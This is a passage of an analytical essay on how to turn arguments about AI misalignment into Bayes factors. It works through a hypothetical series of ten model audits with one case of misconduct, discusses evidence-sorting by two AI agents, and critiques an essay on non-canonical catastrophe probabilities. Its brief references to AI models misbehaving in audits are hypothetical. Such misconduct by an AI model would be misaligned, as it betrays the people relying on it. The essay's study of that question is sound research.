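The choice of reading still matters, because the rows about contrary evidence change only the weights on θ, which are part of the reading. The method turns a large disagreement about strength into a smaller one about shares of evidence. But as the memo shows, a written confession counted once has no more weight than a newspaper article. Counting it ten times brings back the judgement of strength that the method was meant to avoid, although readers can now see and change that judgement.

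The "worst case" is also milder than its name suggests, because the critic can freely choose the rival's predictions but must keep the even spread for the elite theory. If the critic could also insist that the elite theory predicts 95% favourable evidence, the nine-to-three split would count against it by about 3 to 1, even though three quarters of the evidence favours it.

López and colleagues tried the method on six published studies, using two AI agents to sort the evidence, one sympathetic to each study's author and one sceptical. An observation counted only if both agents agreed on its direction, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In a study of how a Catholic party emerged in nineteenth-century Prussia, the agents agreed on ten of 24 observations. Five of the six studies passed when each observation counted once. The sixth, on a Norwegian benefits reform, had a Bayes factor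 of 4.2, which rose to 277 when the researchers counted a revealing letter ten times. The same approach would suit arguments about AI, where supporters and critics could each sort the evidence and keep what they agree on.

A deeper difficulty is getting from a theory to the share of the evidence that should favour it. The elite theory does not imply that most documents will favour it, since successful conspirators may leave few that do. For misalignment, this step can be plainly wrong. Suppose we count each of the nine clean audits as an observation for alignment by default and the one case of misconduct as an observation against it. The formulas then favour alignment by default by 170 to 1, or by 18.5 to 1 in the worst case. But a defender of the misalignment theory who expects today's models to misbehave in 5% of audits predicted this record exactly as well as the rival did. Counting audits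 this way tests only whether most audits are clean, which neither side disputes.

Giving misconduct and clean audits equal weight is wrong here too. If a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of audits and an aligned one in 5%, a single case of misconduct favours misalignment by 2 to 1. A clean audit favours alignment by less than 1.06 to 1, so it takes about thirteen clean audits to cancel one case of misconduct.

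### A range for the ten audits

For the audits, it makes more sense to put the range on the readings themselves. The table gives the Bayes factors for the misalignment claim against the rival's 5% rate for each number of cases the team might find.

| Cases in ten audits | Same for now | Any rate from 0 to 1 | Rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level | 6.6 to 1 against | 613 to 1 against |
| 1 | Level | 3.5 to 1 against | 32 to 1 against |
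| 2 | Level | 1.2 to 1 for | 1.7 to 1 against |
| 3 | Level | 8.7 to 1 for | 11 to 1 for |
| 4 | Level | 94 to 1 for | 213 to 1 for |

The team found one case, so the likelihood ratio ranges from 1:1 to 32:1 against the claim. A reader who began at 50% may end anywhere from 50% down to 3%. That range is wide, but the result doesn't support the claim on any of these readings. Someone who becomes more worried after seeing the result must be using a reading that isn't on the list, and should have to explain what it is.

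If the whole range of likelihood ratios lies on one side of 1, everyone who accepts the list must shift their odds in the same direction, by at least the factor at the end nearer 1. Suppose people who hold the claim have cited misbehaviour by current models as evidence, so they can't use the "same for now" reading. Three cases would then favour the claim by between 8.7 and 11 to 1. Readers who started at 50% would all finish between 90% and 92%, so the choice between the two remaining readings would hardly matter.

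If the range of likelihood ratios ends at 1, as it does in the one case the team found, some readers may leave their probability unchanged, but none may update in the opposite direction from the others.

If 1 lies inside the range, as it does for two cases, the direction of the evidence depends on the reading, which is different from having no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses from a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A probability of 50% would describe both, but a set of probabilities contains only 50% for the tested coin and everything from 0 to 100% for the other. Likewise, a Bayes factor of 1 on every reading means that the test was useless, whereas a range from 30 to 1 against to 30 to 1 for means that it was highly informative for anyone who knows which reading is right.

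Elliott's *How to Read a Representor* describes two interpretations of such a set. On one popular interpretation, each member is one way of making a vague belief precise. On the other, the set represents only the comparisons on which all its members agree. Elliott thinks both have important limitations. For a verbal argument, the first interpretation suits the question of what its author might have meant, while a reader may report the shared comparisons as settled.

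Anyone using a range has to follow each reading through all the evidence. Suppose a second set of ten audits on the same model finds three cases. Combining the end of the first range most favorable to misalignment, which is level, with the most favorable end of the second would give 11 to 1 for misalignment, but those ends belong to different readings. Under a single reading throughout, the two sets together are 2.9 to 1 against misalignment with the 50% rate, 3.6 to 1 for it with the diffuse reading, and still level with "same for now".

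The other precaution is to vary the reading of the rival claim, alignment by default, which the table fixes at a 5% rate. If some of its supporters would accept a rate of only one case in a thousand audits, the range for the actual result runs from 32 to 1 against the misalignment claim to 9 to 1 for it. A fair range has to vary both sides' predictions. The table varies only those of the misalignment claim, while López and colleagues let the critic choose the rival's predictions and kept the other side's fixed.

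### The argument that some probabilities have no canonical value

Even with a range over likelihoods, one still has to choose prior odds, and *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that evidence cannot settle those either. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give it about the same value on the same evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because every new sighting is evidence about the same orbit, but the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe is in dispute.

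The two ideal reasoners described earlier favour hypotheses that are short to describe in their own terms, and the history of AI so far has barely changed those priors. The essay calls the probability of catastrophe *partially identified*, a term from econometrics meaning that the data narrow it to a region but never to a point.

According to the essay, averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, need not bring the two reasoners together, because a change of framework changes the weight of whole families of theories at once. If one family implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and another implies 10%, a reasoner who favours the first by 32 to 1 arrives at 88% overall, and one who favours the second by 32 to 1 arrives at 12%. If they favoured them by only 2 to 1, the figures would be 63% and 37%, so the argument depends on how far apart the frameworks are.

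New evidence may only make their disagreement drift about at random, since the same event can raise one reasoner's estimate and lower the other's.

According to the essay, the event itself is also hard to define. Existential risk often means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Any test that a computer could apply to a simulated future has to give an answer after a finite time, so it will misclassify some futures. A more elaborate test makes fewer mistakes, but its extra details depend on somebody's framework.

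### Replies

Besides the commenter's reply that everyday facts already bear on the mechanism, another objection to the essay is that its two claims about evidence are hard to reconcile. Its proof that priors decide treats the Bayes factor between two theories as the same in every framework. This is correct for fully specified theories, because the length of a theory's description doesn't change the probability it gives the data. But if two reasoners use the same Bayes factor, the same evidence can't move them in opposite directions, as the essay also claims it can. That can happen only if they are comparing bundles of theories and weighting the contents differently, or if they interpret the same verbal theory differently. Either way, they could find out what they disagree about by writing down the probabilities inside their bundles.

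The essay also understates how much evidence safe years provide. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would never wash out the priors. This is true for two theories that make the same predictions about those years. But a theory that puts the risk at 1% a year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about one in 23,000, so they would all but refute it. Most people who worry about AI expect trouble within decades, so safe years should change their estimates much more than those of the essay's ideal reasoners.

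Agreement about a mechanism can also grow. Before anyone had a good theory of orbits, the chance of being hit by something from the sky would have depended on the framework too. Non-canonical probabilities may therefore reflect the current state of a field, which research on how training shapes a system's aims could change.

Forecasters can choose a definition of the event that they can check. The 2023 adversarial collaboration counted extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition misclassifies a civilisation that recovers after 1.1 million years, but such cases can explain hardly any of the disagreement between the forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. Scoring a reading on audits doesn't require a definition of catastrophe.

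Still, nobody's percentage for AI risk by the end of the century is a measurement in the way that an estimate of asteroid risk is.

### Many translations, but not any translation

An argument has no unique likelihood function, but some functions translate it badly, just as a sentence can have several good French translations and countless bad ones. The essay likewise rejects the idea that any function will do, and points out that two frameworks can differ by no more than the number of bits needed to translate one into the other.

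In practice that limit is very loose, and more ordinary limits matter instead. Each bit allows a factor of 2, so ten bits allow a factor of about 1,000, and a one-page English explanation of an unfamiliar concept might take a couple of thousand bits.

The probabilities that a reading of an argument assigns to the possible results can't add up to more than 100%, so a believer can't count both faked and honest results as confirmation. A reading also can't contradict the text. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's models are mostly helpful, so it would be unfair to read their argument as predicting a 90% misconduct rate for those models. Someone who has used one reading to claim credit for a past result has to keep that reading for the next one. The same limits apply to readings of the rival view.

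These limits leave several readings of the misalignment claim, and no rule selects one. The limits can still be enough to show in advance which results would matter. In terms of ranges, the agreed precursor event that the essay recommends is an observation whose Bayes factor is on the same side of 1 under every defensible reading. If both sides accept the diffuse reading, the 50% reading and the rival's 5% rate, any number of cases other than two would qualify. For someone who holds the "same for now" reading, no number of cases would qualify, and the two sides would need a different test.
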